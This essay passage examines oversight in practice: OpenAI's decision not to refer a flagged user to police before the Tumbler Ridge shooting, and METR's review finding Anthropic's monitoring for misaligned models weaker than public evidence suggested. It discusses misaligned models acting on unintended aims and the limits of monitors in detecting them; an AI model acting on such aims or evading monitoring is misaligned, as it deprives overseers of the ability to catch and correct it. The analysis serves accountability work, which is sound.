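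### A flag that people did review

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possibly furthering violent activities. The user had described scenarios involving gun violence, and the system passed the posts to staff. About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, according to The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal. Some urged the company's leaders to do so, The Standard reports, but the leaders decided against it and OpenAI closed the account. In February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

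According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), OpenAI said its threshold for referring a user to the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had not identified credible or imminent planning. It contacted the police after the shooting. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter in April.

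Several parts of human oversight that usually go wrong worked in this case. The software flagged a dangerous user eight months in advance, and people read the posts and had time to argue about them. They disagreed about where to set a threshold that people apply, and the employees who wanted to call the police did not have the authority to decide.

A serious argument for setting a high threshold for police referrals is that many people write about violence, including novelists, gamers and people in distress, and almost none of them go on to kill anyone. If a company referred 1,000 such users and one was a future attacker, police would investigate 999 others, some of whom might come to harm or stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI similarly explains its policy by saying that broader alerts could cause unintended harm.

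This argument works better against automatic referral than against referral in this case. A dozen employees don't debate every violent story, so the account must have stood out. A rule could let staff refer the few cases that divide them without reporting everyone who describes a shooting. But knowing how one case ended makes the warning signs look clearer than they did in June 2025. Judging the rule fairly would require knowing how many similar accounts staff debated, how many they referred, and what the police found. It is also unknown whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since that depends on what the police already knew and what they could lawfully have done.

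Closing the account had little effect by itself. The user opened another one, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Banning one account may be enough to stop someone who was sending spam. But if the person may be planning violence, the company can no longer monitor them through that account, and may lose track of them unless it recognises them when they return.

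### METR's judgement of Anthropic's monitoring

Outsiders can also review how well a company watches its own models. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developers didn't intend. METR assessed this claim in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of its safeguards or training. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

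METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its models for misalignment was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, so readers can't check the judgement. It is still worth taking seriously because METR had seen more evidence than the public. The judgement doesn't cover how well auto mode works for a programmer or how accurately Anthropic bans accounts.

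The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. A reviewer who has only the company's own report can find weak arguments in it, but not an incident the company overlooked.

METR has since gained much better access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have office space at Anthropic and tools broadly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions for information such as customer data. METR is also investigating the four intrusions under a separate agreement, initially for eight weeks, and can read records from outside the period in which they happened. Access to those records could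 matter a good deal, because Anthropic found the January incident only in records that its first search had left out.
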